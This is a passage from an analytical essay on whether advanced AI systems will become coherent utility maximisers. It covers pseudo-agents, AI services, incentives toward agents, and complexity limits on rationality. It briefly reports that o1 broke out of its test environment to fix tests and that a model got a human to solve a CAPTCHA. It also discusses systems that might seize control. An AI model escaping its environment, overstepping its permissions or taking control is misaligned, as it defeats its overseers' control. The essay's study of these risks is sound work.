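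Arbital's version of the premise largely avoids the objection, because it predicts only that advanced systems will look coherent to humans. If a violation is simple enough for us to predict and large enough to matter, a more capable system should be able to find it and have a reason to remove it. Harmless inconsistencies might remain on this version. Bales reaches the compatible conclusion that advanced systems will move closer to being unexploitable, especially in common situations and where exploitation is a serious risk. This is much easier to defend than the original premise, but it leaves open how close they will get.

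### Whether mixed values are an advantage

Heylighen (2026), in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, argues that inconsistency can be useful, whereas the objections so far treat it as a flaw that may not be worth fixing. Evolution has given animals many separate mechanisms for judging what is good or bad for them. A bitter taste makes an animal spit out a berry that might be poisonous, and the sound of a cracking twig can make an approaching animal flee. Nothing adds these judgements up into a single number. The mechanisms compete, so they keep one another in check, and one that loses at first can take over when circumstances change. Heylighen calls the resulting inconsistency "not a bug, but a feature" and doesn't expect superintelligent AI to eliminate it.

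A commenter on Grace's essay observed that obsession and addiction are strongly directed forms of behaviour but have not become dominant among intelligent animals, which generally pursue several goals and settle for less than the maximum of each.

Much of this behavior is compatible with coherence. Heylighen's examples include people who eat without restraint when they are hungry and remember their diet when they are not. A utility function can value food more when someone is hungry. The diet becomes a problem only if the two aims work against each other, as when someone pays for a weight-loss course every January and abandons it every February. Heylighen also says that natural selection weeds out organisms whose mechanisms systematically mislead them, which is a pressure against harmful inconsistency.

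But this kind of selection favours whatever survives, and systems that make rough compromises between competing drives may survive well enough. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) similarly argues that maximising expected utility is not always the best use of an agent's limited resources.

Greater intelligence could even create new inconsistencies. Bales cites the observation that many animals come close to satisfying the axioms of expected utility theory, while humans violate them. A more intelligent agent can draw finer distinctions and form preferences about them, which gives it more chances to contradict itself. Arbital's prediction could still hold for such an agent, because it might have more inconsistencies than a simpler one but fewer that a human could spot.

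## Useful systems that do not maximise a utility function

If the pressure toward coherence is weak, many AI systems could stay inconsistent for as long as people use them. How much that would reduce the risk depends on how useful such systems can be.

### From a thermostat to a mining empire

No physical system can maximise utility exactly, so every human and every machine with something like a goal is a pseudo-agent in Grace's sense. What matters is how close a pseudo-agent comes to maximising. Grace illustrates the range with systems that keep a room at 68 degrees:

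1. A thermostat switches the heating on and off.
2. A better thermostat adjusts the heating with a better algorithm.
3. A smarter system also controls the windows.
4. Something close to a maximiser seizes every well-priced opportunity to keep the room at 68 degrees. It upgrades the house, pays for research, influences the owner's culture and builds a vast mining empire.

The systems all aim for the same temperature, but each has more ways to reach it than the last. If someone leaves a window open in January, the thermostat keeps the heating on, while the third system closes the window. The system with the mining empire might also take action against the person who opened it.

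Grace thinks there may be many useful systems that act even less like maximisers than humans do. She calls these systems weak pseudo-agents. They make some desirable outcome much more likely, but they don't search for new ways to bring it about or modify themselves to pursue it more consistently. She adds that a single scale of how closely systems resemble maximisers may be too simple, because a system could weigh its options very consistently without ever changing its own design, or be very inconsistent and still keep rewriting itself.

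### A house-tidier made of rules

Grace's clearest example of a weak pseudo-agent is a machine that tidies a house by reflex, following a huge number of if-then rules. One rule moves it north if it is in the hallway, and another raises its hands to its waist if it is in the kitchen with its hands by its legs. Together the rules give every part of the machine a direction to move in, whatever the situation. If the designers choose the rules well, following them leads to a tidy house. Grace expects that a similar machine could run someone's social media presence.

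A household robot that only follows rules does not compare a tidy house with an untidy one, so conflicts between its rules do not trigger any correction. Suppose one rule moves cups from the table to the sink, and another moves cups from a full sink to the table. When the sink is full, the robot will carry the same cup back and forth until its battery runs out, because it has no rule to detect wasted electricity. The owner might notice and ask for a new rule, but that would fix only this conflict.

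New circumstances are a bigger problem. If each of 20 objects can be in any of 10 places, there are 10²⁰ possible arrangements, far too many for the designers to write a rule for each. They could manage with 200 rules, one for each object in each place, if the right way to handle an object never depended on the others. But sometimes it does, as when a cup is holding down papers next to an open window.

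The machine also can't find a new route to its outcome. If someone leaves a sofa in the hallway, the rule about moving north will drive the machine into it. A system that searched for ways to tidy the house might go round through the garden, but it might also lock the children out because that keeps the house tidier. Searching makes a system more useful in new situations, but also more likely to do something its owner never wanted.

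Nobody would write all these rules by hand, but training might produce something similar. Grace guessed in 2022 that machine learning was producing systems more like this machine than a maximiser, though she noted that the systems of the time were not the ones to worry about.

### How much maximising buyers want

Weak pseudo-agents can take an objective and pursue it, though not as well as a maximiser. Grace argues on economic grounds that buyers may prefer them anyway. The case for AI risk assumes that a maximiser with a slightly wrong goal does terrible things. If so, milder versions of the same problem should annoy customers long before anyone loses control of the world.

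Suppose a traveller asks for the cheapest way home and forgets to mention sleep, luggage or other passengers. Four booking systems go to different lengths to save money. The numbers are invented:

| What the system does | Benefit to buyer | Harm to buyer | Harm to others | Net for buyer | Net for everyone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follows a fixed list of rules | 4 | 0 | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| Compares every route on sale | 9 | 2 | 1 | 7 | 6 |
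| Also reserves ten seats and cancels nine | 12 | 4 | 3 | 8 | 5 |
| Also breaks into the airline's computers | 13 | 12 | 10 | 1 | −9 |

The buyer chooses the system that reserves ten seats, although society would be better off with one that only compares routes. This matches Grace's conclusion that the market will probably favour more agency than is good for society, but not the maximum. As minor evidence, she observes that employers often prefer staff who predictably follow rules to staff who promote the company's success in unforeseen ways.

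Grace describes what the world might look like if she is right. Some AI systems trade shares, some make films and one tries to make Walmart as profitable as possible. The Walmart system plans strategy and forecasts how the business will develop. It doesn't build nanotechnology to manipulate everybody's brains, because it behaves like a person trying to make Walmart profitable, and such a person wouldn't do that.

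The economic argument is persuasive about harms that buyers can see. It is much less persuasive about a system that behaves well until it has a chance to take control, because its buyers would see the benefits and none of the harm. Better training could also weaken the argument. If the last system in the table did only 4 points of harm to its buyer instead of 12, and nothing else changed, the buyer would gain 9 and prefer it to all the others, even though it would still do 10 points of harm to everyone else.

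### Values that depend on the situation

*Contra strong coherence* argues more broadly that intelligent systems are not naturally strongly coherent. A strongly coherent system has final goals that never change, and its decisions come close to maximising a single fixed utility function. The essay argues that animals instead have values that influence decisions in particular situations and grow stronger or weaker with experience. A parent's concern for safety, for example, might dominate beside a busy road and hardly matter in a library.

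The evidence comes from evolution. Natural selection favoured reproductive success but produced creatures that care about many other things. Fear, play, friendship and love helped our ancestors survive and have children, but people value them for their own sake. Training an AI system for a high score might likewise produce a mixture of values instead of a single-minded pursuit of the score.

The essay's author calls it low-confidence speculation. The example of humans helps both sides, since creatures with shifting, inconsistent values can build cities and do science but can also take over a planet. A commenter added that such agents could build maximisers without changing their own values, for example by putting a capable mind inside a loop that scores every plan against a fixed goal. The author replied that nobody knows how to design a competent maximiser, because sophisticated systems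 come from training rather than explicit design. That may be true now, but more capable AI systems might work out how.

### Drexler's services

Drexler (2019), then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, proposed a way to get superhuman abilities without building a single system with broad goals. *Reframing Superintelligence* calls this approach comprehensive AI services. Each service performs a task, such as translating a document or driving a passenger to an address, within limits on time, resources and scope. One service develops new services, so the collection can cover any task people want without any member pursuing an open-ended aim.

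A translation program can work as a fixed function that turns one text into another and stops. It never makes a series of choices that could conflict, so it trivially satisfies the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms. Shah's twitching robot also satisfied them, but unlike the robot, the translator is useful. Knowing more about the world improves its translations without giving it any plans to affect the world.

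The services don't have to form a single agent, either. One service can propose a plan and a competing one can criticise it, while the client considers both. Drexler argues that fixed functions can't collude, because they can't negotiate or adapt to each other's purposes.

Drexler also disputes the idea that stronger optimisation makes a system more dangerous. Suppose developers score a translation service on the quality of its translations, minus a penalty for the computing power it uses. Any effort it spent on influencing world politics would use computing power without improving the translations, so optimising the service would remove that effort. This argument depends on the objective having limits and the score penalising the right things. For a system with the open-ended aim of making money, influencing politics could pay for itself.

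Drexler expected systems to be specialised because abilities outside a system's task would take too many resources to keep. An efficient translation system, for example, would never plan a vehicle's path. Developers have instead found it worthwhile to build general models that can translate a letter, plan a journey and write a program. This is a problem for Drexler's forecast, but broad abilities don't have to come with broad goals, since a general model can still translate one letter and stop.

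Drexler claims that the practical incentives to build agents more dangerous than services are weak, and that a world with advanced services would be better prepared for such agents. He still predicts that people will build them unless someone actively prevents it, because many researchers want to and advanced services would make it easier. Services might also interact in ways that produce agent-like behaviour nobody intended.

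### Gwern's case for agents

Gwern argues in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* that there are strong incentives to build agents rather than tools. The essay responds to Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, who suggested that advanced AI could work like Google Maps. Such a tool calculates which action would score best and shows the result to a person, who decides what to do. An agent makes the same calculation and then carries out the action.

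Gwern's economic argument is that people slow automated systems down. Suppose a trading decision takes one second, half for the program's calculation and half for a person's approval. Making the program ten times faster reduces the total to 0.05 + 0.5 = 0.55 seconds, a speedup of about 1.8 times. Even an infinitely fast program could only double the speed, a limit that a competitor can avoid by removing the person.

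People can also become a source of mistakes. In "advanced chess", where humans play with the help of computers, grandmasters at first chose most of the moves and used the computer to check for blunders. Gwern writes that by about 2007, players were increasingly winning because the opposing human made errors, including clicking on the wrong square. Customers also mostly want results, and would rather be driven somewhere than receive excellent directions.

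This is a good argument for systems that act without asking, but acting is different from maximising. A thermostat acts without anyone's approval, while a route planner only searches for the best route. A commenter who works in high-frequency trading describes its programs as some of the most autonomous in use, but says that firms tightly restrict what they can do. Gwern's trading example does show how much risk some buyers will accept for speed. Gwern suggests that losses at the trading firm Knight Capital could mount before anyone was able to intervene because no firm can keep many people in the loop and stay profitable.

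Gwern also argues that agents become more intelligent than tools. A system that chooses its own training examples can learn faster. For example, if it has seen 99 photographs of dogs and one of a cat, it can choose more photographs of cats. DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo first learned to predict the moves in human games, which made it about as good as a professional. It became superhuman by playing against itself and exploring positions absent from the human games. A tool that learns only from experts has few examples of how to recover from a terrible mistake, because experts rarely make one.

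Gwern argues that an agent can't be worse than a system that only gives advice, because the agent can always choose to do nothing but give advice. This assumes that the agent can learn when acting is unhelpful. The argument is also only about performance, whereas Grace's buyers care about side effects too.

Most of Gwern's examples of useful choices take place within a computation or during training. Choosing which photographs to study, for instance, is very different from choosing actions that affect people. Drexler also distinguishes the algorithm that trains a system from the product that people use. For example, a self-driving car can benefit from the pooled experience of a fleet without deciding what to learn or changing its own design.

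### Whether new problems require a goal

When Ronny Fernandez asked for a response to Grace's essay, Nate Soares replied that "narrow non-optimizers can exist but won't matter". This applies to the house-tidier, which is narrow and would be no match for a superhuman maximiser. The Walmart system is not narrow, so Soares's reply applies to it only if nothing could plan that well without being an optimiser.

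If nobody has solved a problem, there may be no examples to copy, in which case a system has to try things and keep what works. Gwern gives the example of a robot arm learning to grip an object. Suppose this takes 20 correct movements in a row, with 10 possibilities for each. A random sequence has a 1 in 10²⁰ chance of succeeding, so even an enormous collection of random sequences would probably contain no successes to learn from. If the robot could tell after each movement whether it was getting closer, it would need at most 10 × 20 = 200 tries.

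Solving new problems probably requires search toward some goal, but that doesn't mean the system has one goal across everything it does. AlphaGo searched for moves that would win a game of Go, and it became superhuman at Go without planning for anything outside the game. A system could pursue a different goal in each task and be inconsistent from one task to the next.

The distinction is less reassuring when the task is very broad. *Tools want to become agents* describes asking a tool for the best plan to achieve some goal with the resources its controller has. One of those resources is the AI system itself, which may be better than anything else at carrying out the plan, so the best plan may be to let it act. The controller could refuse, but the tool can recommend this without having any goals of its own.

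*Aren't AIs just tools?*, a page on the website for a book by Yudkowsky and Soares, argues that training AI systems to be more effective tends to make them more driven. Its examples include OpenAI's o1, which broke out of its test environment to fix broken tests, and another OpenAI model, which found a way to get a human to solve a CAPTCHA. Both models used methods that nobody had planned, which a weak pseudo-agent is not supposed to do. But two episodes can't show that either model would pursue the same aim in other situations.

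The disagreement about the Walmart system is about whether it can search widely for profitable strategies while avoiding dangerous ones. Its developers could give it a list of permitted actions, but then it would miss good ideas that aren't on the list. They could instead give it a list of forbidden actions, but it might find a harmful strategy that they hadn't thought of. Grace answers that the system would have learned a pattern of behaviour in which such strategies don't come up. People often work like this. Most managers, for example, never consider blackmailing their customers. It is unclear how reliably a much more capable system would do the same.

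Some of Grace's critics accept that the first highly capable systems may be pseudo-agents, but expect later ones to emerge from rapid self-modification. In their view, a system would keep changing itself until it saw nothing more to improve, and would then look coherent to itself and to us. But trust and reliability could matter more than coherence if many pseudo-agents instead design one another's successors for customers. So part of the disagreement about useful pseudo-agents is about how quickly AI will improve itself.

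### Personal agents in 2026

In September 2026, OpenAI launched personal agents called dots, which *Introducing dots* describes as "always-on agents built to handle everything". Their tasks include scheduling meetings, making travel arrangements, budgeting and debugging computer systems, according to CBS News' *Sam Altman unveils "dots," OpenAI's new AI personal agent*. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said people could delegate ambitious work to them as they would to "a high agency engineer or a chief of staff". The Japanese launch announcement, *dots のご紹介* (2026), says each dot has its own cloud computer, can work around the clock toward its user's goals, and can connect to more than 4,000 apps.

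Gwern was right about the direction of the market. Competition also seems to be pushing developers toward agents. TechSpot's *OpenAI takes on Meta Muse with always-on Dots agents* presents the launch as a challenge to Meta's agent, Muse. According to its headline, the launch came less than a day after OpenAI delayed a newer model, GPT-6.1 Astra, over safety concerns. Developers evidently feel pressure to build agents that do more, but also to hold back systems they don't trust.

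The dots don't resemble the house-tidier. OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT* gives the example of a dot that notices a $300 price cut on a television its user bought a few weeks ago, though the user never asked it to watch the price. It checks whether the shop matches lower prices and starts a refund request once the user approves. A rule could cover this one case, but OpenAI is selling the ability to find such opportunities in general.

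The dots don't look like unrestrained maximisers either. OpenAI's *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026) explains that users give dots goals, define what they can do on their own, and can set "Custom Rules". There is also a separate check before a dot acts, which resembles Drexler's idea of having one service review another, though a single general model does most of the work. Some people outside the company also want limits, as in Tom's Guide's *7 rules you should give your ChatGPT Dot before letting it loose*. As described, a dot is most like an employee who pursues goals resourcefully but needs permission for some decisions.

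This fits Grace's prediction that buyers want a good deal of goal-directedness but not the maximum. However, the evidence is mainly a company's account of its own product, which describes what the agents should do, not how they behave under pressure. The limits also make it harder to tell whether an agent is a maximiser, because a maximiser that could get the refund only with its user's approval would ask for approval too.

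The need for rules is similarly ambiguous. It could mean that customers get the restrained systems they want, or that the agents would go too far without the restraints. Researchers could test this by switching off the checks in simulated tasks and giving an agent an effective way to reach its goal that its user would object to. A weak pseudo-agent would often miss this option, while something closer to a maximiser would keep finding it, even in tasks unlike any in its training.

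## The computational cost of coherence

Grace and Yudkowsky agree that perfect coherence takes too much computation for real systems. How much this matters depends on how far short of coherence a system has to fall. Complexity theory, the study of how much time and memory problems require, gives part of the answer.

### What an exact maximiser would compute

To maximise expected utility exactly, the travel-booking system would need consistent probabilities for everything that could affect a journey, a utility for every outcome, and the best policy for responding to whatever it might observe.

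Suppose 300 yes-or-no facts matter, such as whether a flight is late or a road is closed. They can combine in 2³⁰⁰ ways, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰. A machine that checked 10¹⁸ combinations a second would need about 5 × 10⁵⁴ times the age of the universe to check them all.

The number of plans grows in the same way. A plan is a fixed list of steps, so ten steps with twenty options each make 20¹⁰ plans, or about 10¹³, which the same machine could get through almost instantly. A policy instead chooses each step based on what the system has learned so far. If the system learns the answer to one yes-or-no question after each step, it can face 1 + 2 + 4 + … + 512 = 1,023 different situations. A policy picks one of the twenty options in each situation, so there are 20¹⁰²³ policies, or about 10¹³³¹.

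Faster hardware makes little difference to numbers like these. A machine a million times faster could check every combination for only 20 more facts, or for plans only four steps longer, in the same time.

Still, a problem can be easy even when the number of possibilities is huge. There are about 10⁶¹⁴ ways to order 300 names, but a laptop can alphabetize them instantly because it doesn't have to try every order. To show that a problem is hard, one has to show that it has no such shortcut.

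### Consistent beliefs

There is a shortcut for storing beliefs. In a belief network, also known as a Bayesian network, each fact depends directly on only a few others, which are its parents. The probability of any combination of facts is then a product with one factor for each fact:

Pr(X₁, …, Xₙ) = Pr(X₁ | parents of X₁) × … × Pr(Xₙ | parents of Xₙ).

If none of the 300 facts has more than three parents, the network needs at most 300 × 8 = 2,400 numbers.

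Using the network for inference is harder. Inference means calculating the probability of some facts given others, such as the chance of a missed connection given a storm. Cooper (1990), in *The computational complexity of probabilistic inference using Bayesian belief networks*, proved that exact inference is NP-hard. A problem is NP-hard if a fast algorithm for it would yield a fast algorithm for every problem whose solutions are quick to check. "Fast" means the running time grows no faster than some polynomial in the size of the input. Most computer scientists believe NP-hard problems have no fast algorithms, a conjecture known as P ≠ NP.

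Huggins (2013), in *Complexity of Inference in Bayesian Networks*, explains that the proof works by encoding a logic problem as a network. For example, a host drawing up a guest list might have two constraints: Ann or Bob must come, and if both come, Carol must come too. In the network, a separate fair coin flip decides whether each person comes. Each constraint has a variable that is true if the constraint holds, and a final variable is true if all the constraints hold. Five of the eight possible guest lists satisfy both constraints, so the final variable has a 5/8 probability of being true. With 300 guests and a thousand constraints, deciding whether this probability is above zero means deciding whether any acceptable guest list exists, which is a standard NP-hard problem.

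An agent might settle for approximate probabilities, but these can be just as hard to compute. *Approximating probabilistic inference in Bayesian belief networks is NP-hard* (Dagum and Luby, 1993) showed that no fast algorithm can guarantee an estimate within a fixed margin of the right answer, unless P = NP. Randomized algorithms can't either, under a similar conjecture. Always answering 0.5 guarantees an error of at most 0.5, but according to the textbook section *9.4 Probabilistic Inference*, guaranteeing any smaller error is NP-hard.

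The difficulty comes from conditioning on evidence. Without evidence, the host could estimate the probability of an event by simulating the network many times and counting how often it happens. But to estimate how likely Carol is to come given that all thousand constraints hold, the host would have to discard every simulated guest list that breaks a constraint. There might be none left, and finding a list that satisfies them all is the original puzzle.

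Dagum and Luby (1997) point out in *An Optimal Approximation Algorithm for Bayesian-Inference* that these results apply to networks that may contain conditional probabilities arbitrarily close to 0. They also found a fast randomised algorithm for networks without such extremes. In Huggins's account, the test is how much a fact's probability can vary with its parents. If a flight is late 30% of the time in a storm and 10% of the time otherwise, its probability of being late varies by a factor of three, which is harmless. The host's constraints are certain to hold for some guest lists and cannot hold for others, so the factor is infinite.

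Inference is therefore easier in a noisy world than in one with many strict rules. This helps an agent that forecasts delays, but it helps less with contracts or computer programs, where one fact often determines another with certainty.

### The best policy

The usual model of planning is a Markov decision process. At each step the agent chooses an action, which together with the current state determines its reward and the probabilities of the next state. *The Complexity of Markov Decision Processes* (Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis, 1987) shows how the difficulty of finding the best policy depends on what the agent can observe. The last row of the table is a later result, which *Complexity of Probabilistic Planning under Average Rewards* credits to Madani and colleagues (1999).

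| What the agent observes | Number of steps | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| The whole state | Limited or unlimited | Polynomial in the number of states |
| Nothing | Limited | NP-complete |
| Part of the state | Limited | PSPACE-complete |
| Part of the state | Unlimited | Undecidable |

"Complete" means the problem is among the hardest in its class. PSPACE is the class of problems that a computer can solve using memory that grows polynomially with the size of the input, however long it takes. It includes everything in NP and probably much harder problems. "Undecidable" means that no algorithm always gives the right answer, even with unlimited time. Here the question is whether any policy meets a given target.

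With 1,000 states, twenty options and ten steps, an agent can find the best policy by working backwards from the last step, evaluating only 1,000 × 20 × 10 = 200,000 combinations of state, option and step. But a system described by 300 yes-or-no facts has about 2 × 10⁹⁰ states, far too many to visit one by one. *Complexity of finite-horizon Markov decision process problems* proves that when the description of the system is very compact, computing the best policy takes more than polynomial time.

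Real agents are mostly in the third row, since they rarely see everything that matters. Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis found that, even after unlimited preparation, an agent with polynomial time and memory most likely can't carry out the optimal policy in every problem of this kind. Doing the hard computation in advance, for example by spending years training a neural network that then acts quickly, therefore most likely can't work in general.

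An agent could instead look for the best policy among those with a short description. This is probably easier but still difficult. *The Complexity of Optimal Small Policies* shows that just calculating how well a given small policy performs is complete for a class that lies between NP and PSPACE.

### When coherence makes an agent worse off

In *Computationally Tractable Choice* (2021), the economist Modibo Camara found that trying to choose consistently can be a mistake for an agent that can't find the best option. Camara considers an agent that makes many decisions at once, such as a shopper in a supermarket or an investor with dozens of assets. With n decisions and k options for each, the list of options has only n × k entries, but there are kⁿ ways to choose.

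Camara says that an agent's choices are rational if they maximise the expected value of some continuous utility function, and tractable if an algorithm can make them in polynomial time. The agent has to be able to handle every choice between two lotteries, and every set of separate decisions like the shopper's. Suppose also that the decisions are interchangeable, as they are for an investor who doesn't care which asset a dollar comes from. If P ≠ NP, the agent's choices can be both rational and tractable only if its utility function is a plain sum:

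u(x) = f(x₁) + f(x₂) + … + f(xₙ).

An agent like this can make each decision as if the others did not exist, which is called narrow choice bracketing. For an investor who cares only about total income, deciding this way means being indifferent to risk.

If the decisions are not interchangeable, a rational person can tractably take some dependence between them into account. Someone choosing where to live, whether to buy sunscreen and whether to buy a coat can decide what they would buy in each place, and then choose the place. Camara proves, assuming a conjecture stronger than P ≠ NP, that rational and tractable choices can always be split up in roughly this way, with each decision depending on only a few of those still to come.

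Many reasonable utility functions don't fit these patterns. The following example, adapted from one of Camara's proofs, shows what can then go wrong. A machine will draw one of 100 numbered balls. An investor has 98 decisions to make:

- Decision 1 is between a ticket that pays $1 if ball 1 comes up and a ticket that pays $1 if ball 99 or ball 100 comes up.
- Decision 2 is between a ticket on ball 2 and another ticket on balls 99 and 100.
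- The rest follow the same pattern, up to ball 98.

The investor's utility is the square root of their total winnings. If they consider each decision in isolation, they will always choose balls 99 and 100, because those tickets are twice as likely to pay. They will then have a 2% chance of winning $98 and otherwise get nothing, for an expected utility of 0.02 × √98 ≈ 0.20.

A "greedy" investor takes the decisions in order, remembers what they have chosen, and assumes all later tickets will pay nothing. They begin with a ticket on balls 99 and 100. A second ticket on those balls would add only 0.02 × (√2 − 1) ≈ 0.008 to their expected utility, while a ticket on ball 2 would add 0.01, so they choose ball 2. They choose balls 3 to 98 for the same reason. They win $1 unless ball 1 comes up, for an expected utility of 0.99, which is the best possible.

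The greedy method is fast, and Camara shows that it always gets at least half of the achievable utility if more is never worse and returns diminish. But it gives earlier decisions absolute priority over later ones. This violates continuity, so no utility function describes its choices across all menus. Again assuming a stronger version of P ≠ NP, for many utility functions, including the investor's, every method that is both rational and tractable does arbitrarily badly on some menus as the number of decisions grows.

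Camara then reverses the usual coherence argument by showing that an agent with limited computing power can have good reason, by its own standards, to violate the axioms. The agent can run any rational, tractable method of choosing alongside the greedy method and pick whichever answer has the higher expected utility under its actual utility function. This combined method is not coherent, but it is still tractable, never does worse than the rational method, sometimes does better, and always gets at least half of the achievable expected utility.

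This undermines the assumption that every improvement in performance also makes an agent more coherent. It doesn't make incoherence valuable in itself, because an agent with unlimited computing power would do better still by maximising its real utility function, and one whose utility function is a simple sum loses nothing by being coherent.

### Worst cases and ordinary cases

All these results are about algorithms that have to work on every input. If a problem is NP-hard, any fast algorithm will fail on some inputs, but those inputs may be rare or irrelevant to what an agent cares about.

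Real problems usually have structure that makes them easier. Suppose that an airline uses one plane for 300 flights, and whether each flight is late depends only on whether the one before it was. There are still 2 × 10⁹⁰ possible combinations of late and punctual flights. But if the first flight is late with probability 0.5, and a flight is late 60% of the time after a late one and 10% of the time otherwise, then the second is late with probability

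0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.35.

The same sum gives a probability of 0.275 for the third flight, and 297 more sums give the probability for the last. Methods that exploit this kind of independence are standard in textbooks on inference.

The hardness theorems limit how well an agent can do across all the menus it might face. They do not limit any single decision, because, as Camara notes, an algorithm could store the best answers to any finite number of menus.

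Camara's *Tractable Choice* (2023) answers the objection that worst cases don't matter. An algorithm might take one minute on 99% of inputs and a year on the other 1%. Someone could stop it after a minute and, if it had no answer, pick something reasonable. Camara agrees that this may be a sensible way to decide, but it isn't rational in the sense of the axioms, which require the best choice every time. On this view, the problem is with the definition of rationality.

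That is a fair defence of the theorems, but it also shows how little we can learn from them about AI. A system that makes the best choice 99% of the time and a decent one otherwise would count as irrational, yet for most purposes it would be almost indistinguishable from a perfect maximiser.

Hard cases could be more common when someone creates them on purpose. In another of Camara's examples, a company tells an investor that its profits will be high if there is a route of a certain length through a long list of cities. The company might have built the list around a route it already knew, while the investor would have to solve a very hard problem to find out whether such a route exists. The investor can protect themselves by declining, much as people decline bets with strangers. An agent surrounded by clever rivals would have to decline deals often, and would miss some good ones.

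### Logical induction

Probability theory also requires a coherent agent to be certain of every logical truth, including those that nobody has proved. For example, the agent must assign the claim that the 10¹⁰⁰th decimal digit of π is a 7 a probability of 1 if it is true and 0 if it is false. The announcement for a University of Cambridge session on logical induction points out that meeting this requirement is impossible in general for any agent whose program runs in finite time.

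*Logical Induction* (2016), by Scott Garrabrant and four colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, describes a weaker standard that a machine can meet. A shorter version by the same team, *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017), explains the standard by comparing beliefs to stock prices. A share in a mathematical statement is worth $1 if the statement is true and nothing if it is false. If the system gives a statement a probability of 50% on some day, anyone can buy shares from it or sell shares to it for 50 cents each that day. Meanwhile, a slower process keeps proving theorems.

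Logical induction relaxes the Dutch book requirement that no bookmaker, however clever, can exploit an agent's prices. It requires only that no trader with a polynomial-time strategy can make unlimited profits while risking a limited amount of money.

Suppose the system always charged 5 cents for a share in "the nth digit of π is a 7". If about a tenth of the digits are 7s, a trader who bought one share a day would make an average profit of 5 cents on each, and the total would grow without limit. A logical inductor's prices can't be exploited this way, so they must eventually settle around 10 cents for digits that no fast method can predict. The inductor can learn such patterns long before anyone has computed the digits. Levine suggests that an agent could use the same approach to estimate whether another program will cooperate with it, before finding a proof either way.

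The construction works because every trader has some prices at which it would not trade. Each day the algorithm adds more traders to its list, combines them all into one "supertrader", and searches for prices at which the supertrader would not trade. It searches by brute force, so it is far too slow to use in practice.

The guarantee also applies only in the long run. A logical inductor can have badly inconsistent beliefs for any finite length of time, as long as traders can't keep profiting from them forever. The limit on traders' computing time is arbitrary. A follow-up post, *logical inductors contain logical inductors over other complexity classes*, shows how to guard against traders who can use exponential time by using, on day n, the prices that the original system would reach on day 2^(2ⁿ). Day 3 would use the prices from day 256, day 5 those from roughly day 4 billion, and day 10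 those from a day whose number has 309 digits.

Logical induction shows that there can be a precise standard of coherence for agents with limited computing power. But this standard applies to beliefs rather than preferences or plans, and an agent can meet it and still be exploitable by anyone with more computing power than the traders it guards against.

### Whether a smarter system would look coherent

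Yudkowsky addresses the computational difficulty of coherence in *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities*. He argues that if a machine makes circular choices only because avoiding them is too hard to compute, "we won't see that either with our tiny human brains", so we might as well think of the machine as coherent.

Arbital develops this into the thesis that sufficiently optimised agents appear coherent. It starts with an example in which even an advanced system would give incoherent answers. Suppose someone asks the system how likely a theorem is to be true, and it answers 30%. A little later they ask how likely the theorem and a particular lemma are to both be true, and it answers 50%. The two together can't be more likely than the theorem alone. But the system never held both opinions at once, because the second question reminded it of a lemma that would help to prove the theorem.

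Arbital gives two ways to rescue the thesis. The first is that advanced agents may strictly obey some weaker standard that allows for limited computing power. Yudkowsky finds this plausible, but nobody knows exactly what the standard would be. Logical induction is a candidate for the part that concerns beliefs. Yudkowsky prefers to rely on the second, which is the argument that an advanced system would already have removed any violation that humans could predict and that left it worse off.

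This is a strong argument about predictable mistakes, but the two versions of the reply are not equivalent, because we can often notice a mistake that we couldn't have predicted. In the lemma example, anyone who wrote down both answers would see that they conflict. Checking whether a system's answers conflict takes far less ability than producing them, so a system could be much smarter than us and still contradict itself in ways we can see.

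Being unable to predict a system's particular mistakes also doesn't by itself justify treating it as though it makes none. Arbital calls this inference an implicit step and reports no relevant case so far where it fails. But an airline that can't predict which flights will be late still knows that some will be. Suppose a system acts inconsistently in 2% of its decisions, and we can't tell which. Assuming coherence gives us the best guess about any one decision, but if the lapses are independent, the chance of 100 decisions without a lapse is only 0.98¹⁰⁰, or about 13%.

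Yudkowsky gave the thesis a probability of 85%, and gave a 75% probability that any AI system powerful enough to threaten humanity's existence would have undergone strong, general optimisation. If the 85% figure assumes such optimisation, the argument has about a 64% chance of applying to a system that powerful. Arbital allows that someone might produce a powerful but incoherent system by running fixed algorithms on an enormous amount of hardware and preventing the system from improving itself. There might also be an undiscovered alternative that is better than probability theory and expected utility. For these reasons, Arbital advises against any approach to safety that depends on advanced AI being coherent.

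### Wei Dai's exceptions

Wei Dai, who writes about decision theory and AI safety, listed three ways the thesis could be false, each with a reason why the exception might not last.

**Unfamiliar situations.** Like Bales, Dai thinks a system may be less coherent in situations unlike its training. However, training on a wide enough range of situations could produce a system that explicitly maximises expected utility, and it might keep doing so in any situation. Dai adds that its goals could then be very hard to predict outside its training, and thinks humans are a good example of this.

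If developers penalise the use of computing power, as Drexler suggested, an AI system can do better by tolerating some inconsistency than by using the computation needed to remove it. But the real price of computation keeps falling, so developers would have to penalise its use as if it were more expensive than it is. Any developer who stopped doing this would gain a large advantage over the rest.

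Developers may prefer an incoherent system if they are unsure which moral theory is right and don't know how to build a system that is both coherent and acceptable. The computer scientist Peter Eckersley discussed systems that pick a moral theory at random for each decision. Such a system might spend money on a project on Monday and cancel it on Tuesday, and its developers might think this better than committing it to one theory. But while acting on one theory, the system might permanently rewrite itself to favour that theory. It could also merge the theories through a compromise, as John and David did with their pizza preferences.

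The exception for unfamiliar situations seems the most important, because it doesn't depend on anyone deciding to keep a system incoherent. A chance to take control from humans would presumably be unlike most of the situations in a system's training. But a system could be coherent enough to take that chance even if it had never consistently maximised anything before, so the exception is weak grounds for confidence.

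### How much inconsistency has to remain

If the usual conjectures are true, no AI system will be exactly coherent on every problem it could face. This limit also applies to beetles, people and superintelligences, so it can't show that advanced AI will be less coherent than people. It also doesn't contradict the more careful versions of the coherence argument. AI Impacts states the conclusion as "advanced AI will maximize EU [expected utility], roughly".

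How far a system falls short of coherence depends on how often it is inconsistent and how much it loses as a result, and the theorems don't usefully quantify either. They are compatible with a system that makes one trivial mistake in a million decisions. In the worst cases, they are also compatible with beliefs no better than assigning a probability of 0.5 to everything, so we can't assume that a system close to the limits of its computing power will also be close to coherent.

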